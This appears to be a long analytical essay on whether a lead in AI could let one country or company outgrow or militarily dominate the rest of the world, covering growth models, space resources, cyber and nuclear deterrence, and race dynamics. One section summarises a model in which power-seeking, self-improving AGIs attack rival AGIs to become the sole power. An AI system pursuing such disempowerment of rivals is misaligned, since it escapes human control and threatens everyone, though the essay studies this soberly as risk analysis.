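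Davidson accepts that spying would decline, but he expects the copiers to have powerful AI too, either their own or the leader's. Copying from a finished product should then speed up about as much as inventing does. Who is right depends on how much worse the followers' AI is during the months that matter. Chinese models have so far trailed American ones by well under a year on most measures. That lag would be a minor handicap at today's pace of progress but a crippling one at 100 times that pace.

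Technology does not automatically spread, even over centuries. Income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*. Countries with factories, engineers and capital caught up with Britain, while many others fell further behind. A country that leads in AI might therefore outgrow much of the world without trying, but still fail to outgrow China or Europe.

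Davidson sees two ways a country with a lead in AI might try to outgrow the rest of the world. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI to run the government and block any trade it chose. More probably, the United States and its allies would extend today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### Would the winners turn on each other?

Davidson's last objection is that some members of a bloc that outgrows the rest of the world could then outgrow the other members. If 100 people each control 1 percent of world output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

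He gives four reasons why they might join anyway. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might hold the bloc together. Members might use AI to make binding promises not to split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the reasons about shared ideology and a single country's government the most compelling.

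The fourth doesn't help the bloc that already has a majority, because no government rules all its members. The American government could prevent a split at home, but it would first have to double the country's share of world output. Allies who expected to be next might well keep their own links to the outside, which would spread the technology further.

### Economists who doubt that growth will explode

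Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. In a 2021 report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and judged it "plausible but far from certain" by 2100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls that report useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method.

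The simple equation's result depends heavily on the exponent of Y. With kY^p in place of kY², the growth rate becomes kY^(p−1), so the larger economy grows faster only if p is greater than 1. If p is 1, shares stay constant, and if p is even slightly below 1, the smaller economy catches up.

Forecasts of growth from AI vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, from an extra 0.12 percent a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and by less than 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn because success is hard to measure.

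Low estimates of this kind provide little information about AGI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that one widely cited forecast in effect holds AI at its 2023 level for a decade.

The Stanford economist Chad Jones raises a more serious objection, because he considers far more capable AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he argues that growth is limited by weak links, the steps in production that hold back the rest. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. In his account, growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of such steps, so the large gains come late.

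*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this kind to American data. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's estimates that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth rises to 13 percent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), which itself forecasts at least 30 percent. At 13 percent, output would double in just under six years, but Davidson's argument depends on output doubling every couple of years.

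Binder answers that if people must still do one task in 20, and the workers freed from the other 19 can all move into it, production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. By the same reasoning, automating half of all tasks would only double output, which is Jones's point, and automating 99 percent would allow a hundredfold increase. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that a last 1 percent of human oversight would block explosive growth, but by this arithmetic the block might come only after output had doubled more than six times. Workers can't move between tasks so easily in practice, though, since a builder, for example, may not be able to check the work of an AI chemist.

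Binder also estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots could do all the work and the economy reinvested everything, physical output would double about once a year, with no new technology. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar doubling time, about a year, for robot factories that use current physical technology. Growth would be slower in the first few years because almost none of the robots exist yet. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years.

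Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Binder counts steel, machines and power rather than GDP. When machines make some goods very cheap, those goods count for less in GDP, and services that only people can provide count for more. GDP could therefore grow modestly even while factory output grew very fast. Factory output matters more in a contest between states because it determines how many drones and shells each can build.

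Binder's calculation gives Davidson's argument less support than it seems to. Doubling every year is exponential growth, so it would preserve the ratio between countries growing at that rate, and the leader's advantage would come from starting first. Binder notes that a two-year head start means four times the production. The present ratio of the United States to the rest of the world is 1 to 3, and a factor of four would raise it to 4 to 3, or 57 percent of the total. A one-year head start would raise the American share only to 40 percent, and the slow first years would reduce both figures. With leads as short as those of recent years, the United States would probably need superexponential growth or the help of its allies to get past half.

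### The race for the solar system

A leading country could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have far more power than all the others. It could collect this energy with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar panels orbiting the sun.

Davidson thinks that claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output because its technology is better. Technology will eventually approach its limits, and the other countries will then catch up. But if the leader has claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, it will still have them when everyone's technology is equally good, provided it can defend them.

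This doesn't explain how a country would get so far ahead. If each country claims resources in space in proportion to its economy, one with 60 percent of world output gets 60 percent of the solar system, and its share doesn't change. Expanding into space makes a country dominant only if arriving first lets it take much more than its proportional share.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that a country with a lead in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Solar collectors would power the mining that supplies material for more collectors, so most of the growth would come at the end. In one published plan, a builder gathers 99 percent of the material in the last four years of a 31-year project. The essay estimates that if someone started with $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

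The technology for large-scale industry in space is far from ready. A commenter on the essay likens the gap between today's efforts to use materials in space and a self-replicating factory in the asteroid belt to the gap between a medieval blacksmith's forge and a gigafactory. Davidson, also in the comments, suspects that growth on Earth could decide the outcome before space becomes important.

The United States has a head start in reaching orbit. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss how SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. They also discuss scarce orbital slots and the advantage of building from material already in space rather than launching it from Earth. Keeping others out of space would be harder. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds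 that rockets with better shielding could probably get through a deliberately created debris field, though a powerful first mover might find better ways to stop launches.

### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks one company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but calls the idea "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might protect by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. It would then have nearly all the world's cognitive labour but very few of its factories and machines.

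The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far more than one company could buy. Davidson supposes that the company buys $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months (1 trillion × 2^9). It would have about $1.7 trillion if its capital doubled once a year, as he expects just after AGI.

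Davidson later decided that he had set the start of the company's build-out too early. It might begin only after an intelligence explosion had made the company's AI much better than the first AGI, and such AI could perhaps design machines that copy themselves every month. He now considers the scenario more plausible than he first did.

A company would have one advantage over a country, since it could refuse any sale that helped its competitors. But it would need an unusually long lead. Since early 2024, no AI lab has stayed ahead on public measures for close to nine months, except perhaps with unreleased models. The company would also need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base that it could convert to making weapons.

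## Would advanced AI favour attack or defence?

A country or company that couldn't outgrow its rivals might still defeat them by force. Its chances would depend partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. For wars over land, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express the balance as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on its own. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. They were answering critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and couldn't be measured.

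The ratio of the cost of attack to the cost of defence also leaves out timing. A leader in AI might strike before its rival had any defence ready, even if that defence would have been cheap.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models two AGIs that seek power, plan ahead and can improve themselves. The first has a reason to disable the second before it becomes a threat, and the second has a reason to protect itself. In the model, whether the world ends up with one power or two depends on whether the first is ready to attack before the second is ready to defend itself.

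The model has four durations:

- takeoff time (TT), from when an AGI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence;
- lag time (LT), the delay between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's;
- attack time (AT), how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack;
- defence time (DT), how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

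If the clock starts with the first AGI's takeoff, its attack comes at TT + AT. The second AGI's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attack therefore succeeds if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT,

and subtracting TT from both sides leaves

AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time cancels out in the model because it is the same for both AGIs. A slow takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. If the second AGI's takeoff lasted two months longer than the first's, the lag would grow by two months.

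Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples that treat each duration as normally distributed. They don't specify units, so the figures here are assumed to be in days. In one example, the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The attack therefore comes an average of 57 days before the defence is ready. The standard deviation of that difference is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days, so one power is practically certain to win.

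In the other example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, so the defence is ready 12 days before the attack on average. With standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, the difference has a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, and the probability of a single winner is about 0.003.

These extreme results depend on assuming that the lag is known to within a few days. In the second example, if the lag's standard deviation were 15 days rather than 3, the probability of a single winner would be about 0.22.

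The condition can also be written as AT − DT < LT, which means that the attacker wins if the extra time an attack takes, compared with a defence, is shorter than the lag. So if AI speeds up attack and defence in the same proportion while the lag stays the same, the leader gains. In the second example, an attack takes 27 days longer than a defence, which is more than the 15-day lag. If everything but the lag went three times as fast, the attack would take 10 days and the defence 1, and the 9-day difference would no longer protect the follower.

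Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same reasoning in the other direction when they suggest limiting the resources that AGIs can use. If an attack takes 100 units of time and a defence takes 50 plus a lag of 51, the attacker narrowly wins because the defence is not ready until 101. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready at 126.

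### What if the victim can hit back?

The model makes it easy for one power to win because it defines an attack as an action that permanently disempowers any target without a defence. It also treats the outcome as certain once the durations are known, so having a defence ready a day late instead of a day early changes the result from complete protection to none.

Bostrom argues that the shape of takeoff matters because it determines how much more capable the leader is at the moment of conflict. In his example, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a point where progress becomes much faster, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the fast stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if the chance of victory depended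 on relative capability, and such dependence seems more realistic for most kinds of war.

In a later version of the model, each AGI weighs the possible outcomes before acting. If p is its probability of winning, it attacks when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing)

is greater than the value of not attacking. If failure costs it nothing, it will attack on any chance of success. Retaliation enters here as a penalty for failure, and a severe enough penalty makes even a probable victory unattractive.

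Having several rivals also discourages an attack. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals would have only a 59 percent chance of defeating them all (0.9^5), if the chances were independent. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend first. AI companies keep some of their best models private, so real rivals might also be unsure who is ahead.

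Nuclear weapons change the model more deeply, because a nuclear state already has its defence, the ability to retaliate, when the race starts. An AI leader would have to take that ability away. Even a target that had lost control of its territory could destroy the attacker's cities.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike removes the enemy's ability to retaliate, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least

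V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose D is 100 and the cost of the attempt is negligible. The prize must be worth at least 900 if the strike has a 10 percent chance of working, 100 if it has a 50 percent chance, and 11 if it has a 90 percent chance.

The paper contrasts this with an AGI race, where it assumes that the loser has no second strike because the winner will dominate it in every domain. That assumption is the point in dispute. If the loser still has nuclear submarines at sea, the formula for the nuclear standoff still applies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more cautious about their own model, which they say grew out of a picture of cybersecurity in which one successful attack could destroy an AGI completely, and doesn't naturally describe conventional war.

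### What happens when both sides invest more?

AI will make it cheaper to produce many weapons and to search large amounts of software for flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask whether attackers or defenders benefit if both do more of everything.

They take software flaws as an example. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that the defender missed. Any given flaw has a (N − D)/N chance of being one that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

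A × (N − D)/N,

where neither side can find more than N.

If there are 100 flaws and the two sides are equally good at finding them, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, and more searching helps the attacker. Once the defender finds more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

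They find the same pattern in land invasions. An attacker usually needs a large local advantage to break through, 3 to 1 by a traditional rule of thumb, and gets it by concentrating troops at a weak point. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its troops along the French coast. With far larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible beach more easily.

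Missile defence is different because, if each defending missile has a fixed chance of missing, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number of attacking missiles that get through. The defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to prevent this, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that anyone could build one, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

A lead in AI differs from scaling because one side improves more than the other. In the software example, an attacker that finds 90 flaws can use 81 of them against a defender that finds 10, but none against a defender that finds all 100, however good the attacker's AI is. A follower can therefore be safe without catching up, as long as its own AI is good enough to find every flaw. A follower can't complete its defence against missiles in this way, because a richer attacker can always fire more.

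### Cyber

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026 leave little doubt that AI is getting much better at attacking. But the targets in these tests weren't using equally good AI to defend themselves, so the results are better evidence of what attackers can do than of whether AI favours attack or defence.

Better tools for finding flaws also help the people who maintain software. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists threat detection, risk assessment and automated security operations among AI's defensive uses. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that attackers and defenders who use automated tools may find more of the same flaws than human experts would. If so, defenders are more likely to have already fixed the flaws an attacker finds, which shifts the balance towards defence even before defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

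AI companies can help defenders by letting software maintainers use a new model before anyone else. Suppose that attackers with an older model find 50 of 100 flaws. If defenders have the same model and patch half of those 50, 25 remain usable. If defenders have a newer model that finds 90% of flaws, they patch 45 and only 5 remain. Open-weight models have recently lagged four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking, so such a head start might last about that long against criminals who rely on them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly propose that AGI developers use AI to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker can use them.

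Early access does much less to stop the leader itself. A government that controls the best model would decide which foreign hospitals, power companies and ministries got early access, and would probably leave out its main rivals. If it found 90 flaws in a rival's software, and the rival found and fixed 50, including 45 of the same ones, the government would still have 45 to use. Early access could therefore make the world safer from criminals while widening the leader's advantage over other states.

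Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi expects automated attacks to expose old systems, many connected to critical infrastructure, that were protected partly by their obscurity. If defenders find all 100 flaws but can't patch 10 of them, because the supplier has gone out of business or the machine can't be switched off, attackers can still use those 10. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders reach the safe end of the table only if they find and fix flaws faster than programmers, or their AI systems, introduce them.

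Attackers probably have the advantage for the next few years, at least against poorly maintained systems. Defenders have a good chance of gaining it later if AI makes fixing vulnerabilities as easy as finding them. Even before then, a state whose networks fail can usually repair them, so hacking alone seems unlikely to end its independence. An attack on the systems that control its weapons would be the exception.

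### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss three ways an attacker could remove it. The attacker could destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survive.

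The submarines are the hardest to destroy. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar is much less useful underwater because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. Sound travels further, but only at low frequencies, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are also so quiet that nuclear-powered ones have collided underwater without detecting each other.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources. Sonar might pick up a trace of noise, a magnetic sensor a slight disturbance from the steel hull, and a radar satellite a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could fill gaps in coverage. Winter-Levy thinks this would still be an extremely hard technical problem. The drones have limited endurance, some sensors would have to sit in waters that the submarines' owner patrols, and the owner could jam signals or play recordings of submarines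 through underwater speakers. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick's view that ballistic missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

The attacker must also find every submarine. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could make victory meaningless. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60 percent. If the chance for each is 99 percent, the chance of destroying all ten is about 90 percent.

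However, if AI leads to a breakthrough in detection, the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. A method that worked on one submarine might work on all the similar ones, and then the chance of destroying all ten would be close to the chance of destroying one. Britain relies on submarines alone, so such a breakthrough would endanger its whole deterrent. Russia and China also have missiles on trucks, and the United States also has silos and bombers.

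Mobile launchers look more vulnerable than submarines. Russia and China can scatter theirs in a crisis and hide them under netting or bridges or in tunnels. But AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that a launcher is easy to destroy once an attacker knows its current position. *AI and ISR*, a forum post, argues that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could plausibly keep an almost continuous watch on most of the areas where launchers operate, with AI searching the images. Decoys and tunnels would make that search harder, so this coverage would not guarantee that launchers are identified.

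Silos have known locations, but destroying a hardened one requires almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Silo crews can react faster than any other part of the nuclear force, so the attacker would have to hit the silos, the trucks and the submarines within minutes of one another. The same article, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, concludes that a fully successful strike is nearly impossible today.

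Missile defence could make up for an incomplete strike. Suppose 100 warheads survive and the attacker fires two interceptors at each one. If every interceptor has an 80 percent chance of working, four warheads get through on average (100 × 0.2²). AI might raise the chance to 95 percent, reducing the average to a quarter of a warhead. But if the retaliating side adds 300 convincing decoys, the 200 interceptors can engage only half of the 400 objects, and more than 50 real warheads get through on average. The result depends mostly on whether AI can tell the warheads from the decoys.

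The remaining route is to attack command and control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AI can improve cybersecurity, but that in an adversary's hands it could also pose new threats to nuclear command. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might knock out command centres especially quickly. This route is attractive because the attacker wouldn't have to find every weapon, only stop the launch order from reaching them. But the attacker would have to know that the order would fail everywhere, and couldn't test this in advance.

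Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would work protects the defender. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI system knows the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would still risk losing several cities if the system were wrong. A leader in AI might have excellent evidence that a strike would succeed, but it would have no experience of a real one to check that evidence against.

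### How fast can the defender respond?

Most of the case for continued deterrence depends on states having time to respond to new threats, for example by making submarines quieter, building more launchers or changing their communications. For a period between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It never used this advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union still had launchers on land, so we can't infer from this what a government would do if it could find all of a rival's nuclear forces.

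*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states usually take a very long time to modify strategic weapons. If AI sped up science enough, an attacker might find weaknesses faster than the defender could fix them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reports similar worries among its scientific advisers that rapid commercial innovation could undermine plans to replace Cold War arsenals with newer weapons of the same kind. For example, a submarine entering service in the 2030s may have to stay hidden for decades from sensors not yet invented.

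The Lag-Attack-Defence model is useful here if we treat the countermeasure as the defence. An attacker needs time to work out how to find submarines and build the sensors, and the defender needs time to notice and respond. An AI lead of a few months will rarely be enough if the attacker's sensor network takes five years to build, because much of that work will be visible. If an intelligence explosion cut the building time to a few months, the same lead might be decisive. Lalwani agrees that a very fast takeoff could change the answer. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes a similar point about "wonder weapons" that a side with a large enough AI lead could develop.

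States could react before such a breakthrough happens. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the mere impression that an enemy can find nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that a state that feared for its second strike might add new kinds of nuclear weapons or adopt a policy of launching as soon as it detects an attack. Launching on detection makes a disarming strike much harder, but a false alarm could then start a war. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch that hadn't happened.

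Some states might go further and automate the decision to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to help ensure retaliation if a first strike cut off its leaders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the case for such systems, that a state could retaliate even after losing its command network, and the case against them, that automation makes an accidental launch more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A growing lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without making conquest easier.

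The large arsenals are already growing. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their nuclear forces and deploy more strategic weapons. More weapons in more places would make a disarming strike harder, though Kimball regards the build-up as dangerous in itself.

Overall, the evidence suggests that nuclear states could still strike back after an attack as long as AI progress leaves them years to respond. It doesn't settle whether they could during a sudden intelligence explosion. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a first mover could conquer or coerce many of the others unless a nuclear ally protected them. Nuclear weapons also protect their owners best when something vital is at stake. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't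 force Russia to give way on issues Russia cares about enough. The United States can still grow richer, though, and Russia is unlikely to start a nuclear war to stop it.

### Drones and biological weapons

In a drone war, an attacker sends many cheap drones against one target, and the defender sends its own drones to stop them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to help the attacker at first, but they think the defender might benefit as swarms keep growing. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might leave no gap for attackers to get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and note that guns or other weapons may matter more than defensive drones.

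Their scenario concerns an attack on one target, such as an aircraft carrier. Conquering a country is much harder because the attacker must also hold the territory and govern people who may resist. Drones could help the defender by making it harder to move troops across open ground, but they could also replace the soldiers and police that an occupier would otherwise need. In either case, the country with more factories would have a large advantage. Since both sides can build up over several years, drones seem more likely to make an existing industrial lead more useful than to turn a lead of a few months into dominance.

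Biological weapons are harder to fit into this framework, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. An attacker needs only one gap through which a disease can spread, whereas the defender must protect a large part of the population faster than the disease moves. AI might help people design pathogens, but also detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Making and distributing a vaccine would still take time. A country can put in place protection that works against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air and good masks, before it knows what the threat is.

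For the near future, attack therefore looks easier than defence in biology. That is alarming if the attacker only wants to kill people, but less useful to a would-be ruler. A contagious disease could reach the attacker's own population, so the attacker would have to protect its people without anyone noticing. The disease would also take days or weeks to disable the victim's government and armed forces, leaving time for nuclear retaliation if the victim could identify the attacker. Biological weapons may be more useful to small groups that want to cause or threaten a catastrophe than to a leader who wants to win.

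### Are star systems defensible?

Space matters to this dispute because whoever holds a star system might hold it for millions of years. If defence is much easier than attack there, early claims could lock in the distribution of power, but if attack is easier, a dominant power could keep expanding at others' expense.

The main argument for defence is that stars are far apart. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, so a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach it. Light from the launch would arrive after 4.2 years, giving the defenders almost 38 years of warning if they see it. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, this means the attack takes so long that a lead of months or years hardly matters.

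The defenders would also have a whole star's energy and all the material around it, while the attackers would have to bring their forces with them. An army that wants to take over the system must slow down as it arrives, when it is within range of the defenders.

Speed weakens these advantages. If the fleet travelled at 90 percent of the speed of light, defenders could see its launch less than six months before it arrived. An attacker that only wanted to destroy would not need to slow down. At a tenth of the speed of light, a single kilogram carries about as much energy as 100,000 tons of TNT. Planets and large structures follow predictable paths, so they are easy to aim at from far away. Defenders could spread out into many small habitats that change course, or put clouds of dust in the way of incoming objects, but nobody knows how such a contest would end between civilisations with mature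 technology.

If each side could destroy the other's star systems but not capture them, the result might resemble nuclear deterrence, with retaliation arriving decades later. That would protect settled systems from conquest, but only if the victim could retaliate before the attack arrived or from somewhere else.

Defensible star systems also wouldn't help anyone who hasn't reached them. A power that already dominated the solar system could send the first settlers everywhere and would meet no defenders. Distances within the solar system are far shorter, so a war there would be more like a war on Earth than one between stars. The case that star systems would be defensible is fairly strong, but it concerns whether a distribution of power would last, not who would hold power at the start.

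### Can one domain decide the outcome?

Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance rather than "the" balance, because it varies with the objective, the kind of conflict and the actors. AI seems likely to favour attack in biology for some time, and in hacking until defenders can patch most of the vulnerabilities they find. It could favour either side in drone warfare. In nuclear conflict, retaliation probably keeps the advantage unless AI progress becomes very fast. The case for defence is stronger in interstellar conflict, but there is much less evidence for it.

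These domains affect one another. A cyber advantage is far more useful if it reaches nuclear command systems, and drones are more useful if they can follow mobile launchers. But an attacker that wants to dominate a nuclear state must overcome every secure means of retaliation, so an advantage in only three of the four domains may achieve nothing. A decisive victory over another major power is therefore less likely than one might expect from a list of AI's possible weapons.

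Even a partial shift towards attack could be harmful. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger, because they can keep the peace with few arms. When attack is much stronger, war is likely but tends to be short and small. They do worst in between, where they must arm heavily to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. If AI erodes nuclear deterrence without removing it, the great powers could enter this middle range long before any of them could defeat the others.

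## Would rivals race for dominance, and would a winner use it?

The fear of a race to lock-in combines three claims: companies and states race because they expect whoever reaches superintelligence first to dominate, the winner could dominate, and it would then impose its will on everyone else. Only the first claim has to be true for a race to happen. Nuclear states could probably still retaliate against an AI leader unless progress became very fast, but a government that believes they couldn't may race anyway.

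The first atomic bomb came out of such a race. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build it feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience.

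In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND Corporation researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also worry about an all-out AGI race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that the country avoids disaster whether or not that expectation is right.

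### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

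A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or es, so the gain is εes/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

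s = µ / (en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five bitter enemies choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. If there are two teams and e falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

This changes if every team knows every team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ, while losing to the leader is worth s(1 − e), so the second team has no reason to try as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. When the race is close, Δ is small and the leader takes hardly any precautions.

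The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, ignorance of capabilities is never worse than knowledge of them. If teams know their own capabilities, sharing that information can help when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, as in the third row. Real AI labs are probably closest to the last column, since public tests rank their models every few weeks, although these rankings leave out unreleased models.

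The model covers only shortcuts on safety, not war or sabotage. It counts a winner whose AI works as intended as a success, even if that winner then rules the world forever. Fear of lock-in enters the model only through e, which measures how much a team dreads a rival's victory. A team that expects that victory to be permanent will dread it more and take more shortcuts, so warnings about lock-in could make a race more dangerous.

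### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

A government that races to protect itself must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. It must also believe that other governments know this and care about their survival, since otherwise they would not be racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both premises for the sake of argument and try to show that they make racing extremely dangerous.

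One danger of a race is war. If China knew that an American project would remove its ability to retaliate, it would have a reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if China failed to see what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would take a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Spying makes things worse for the leader, because leaks would let China catch up, while preventing them would give China a reason to attack.

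Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

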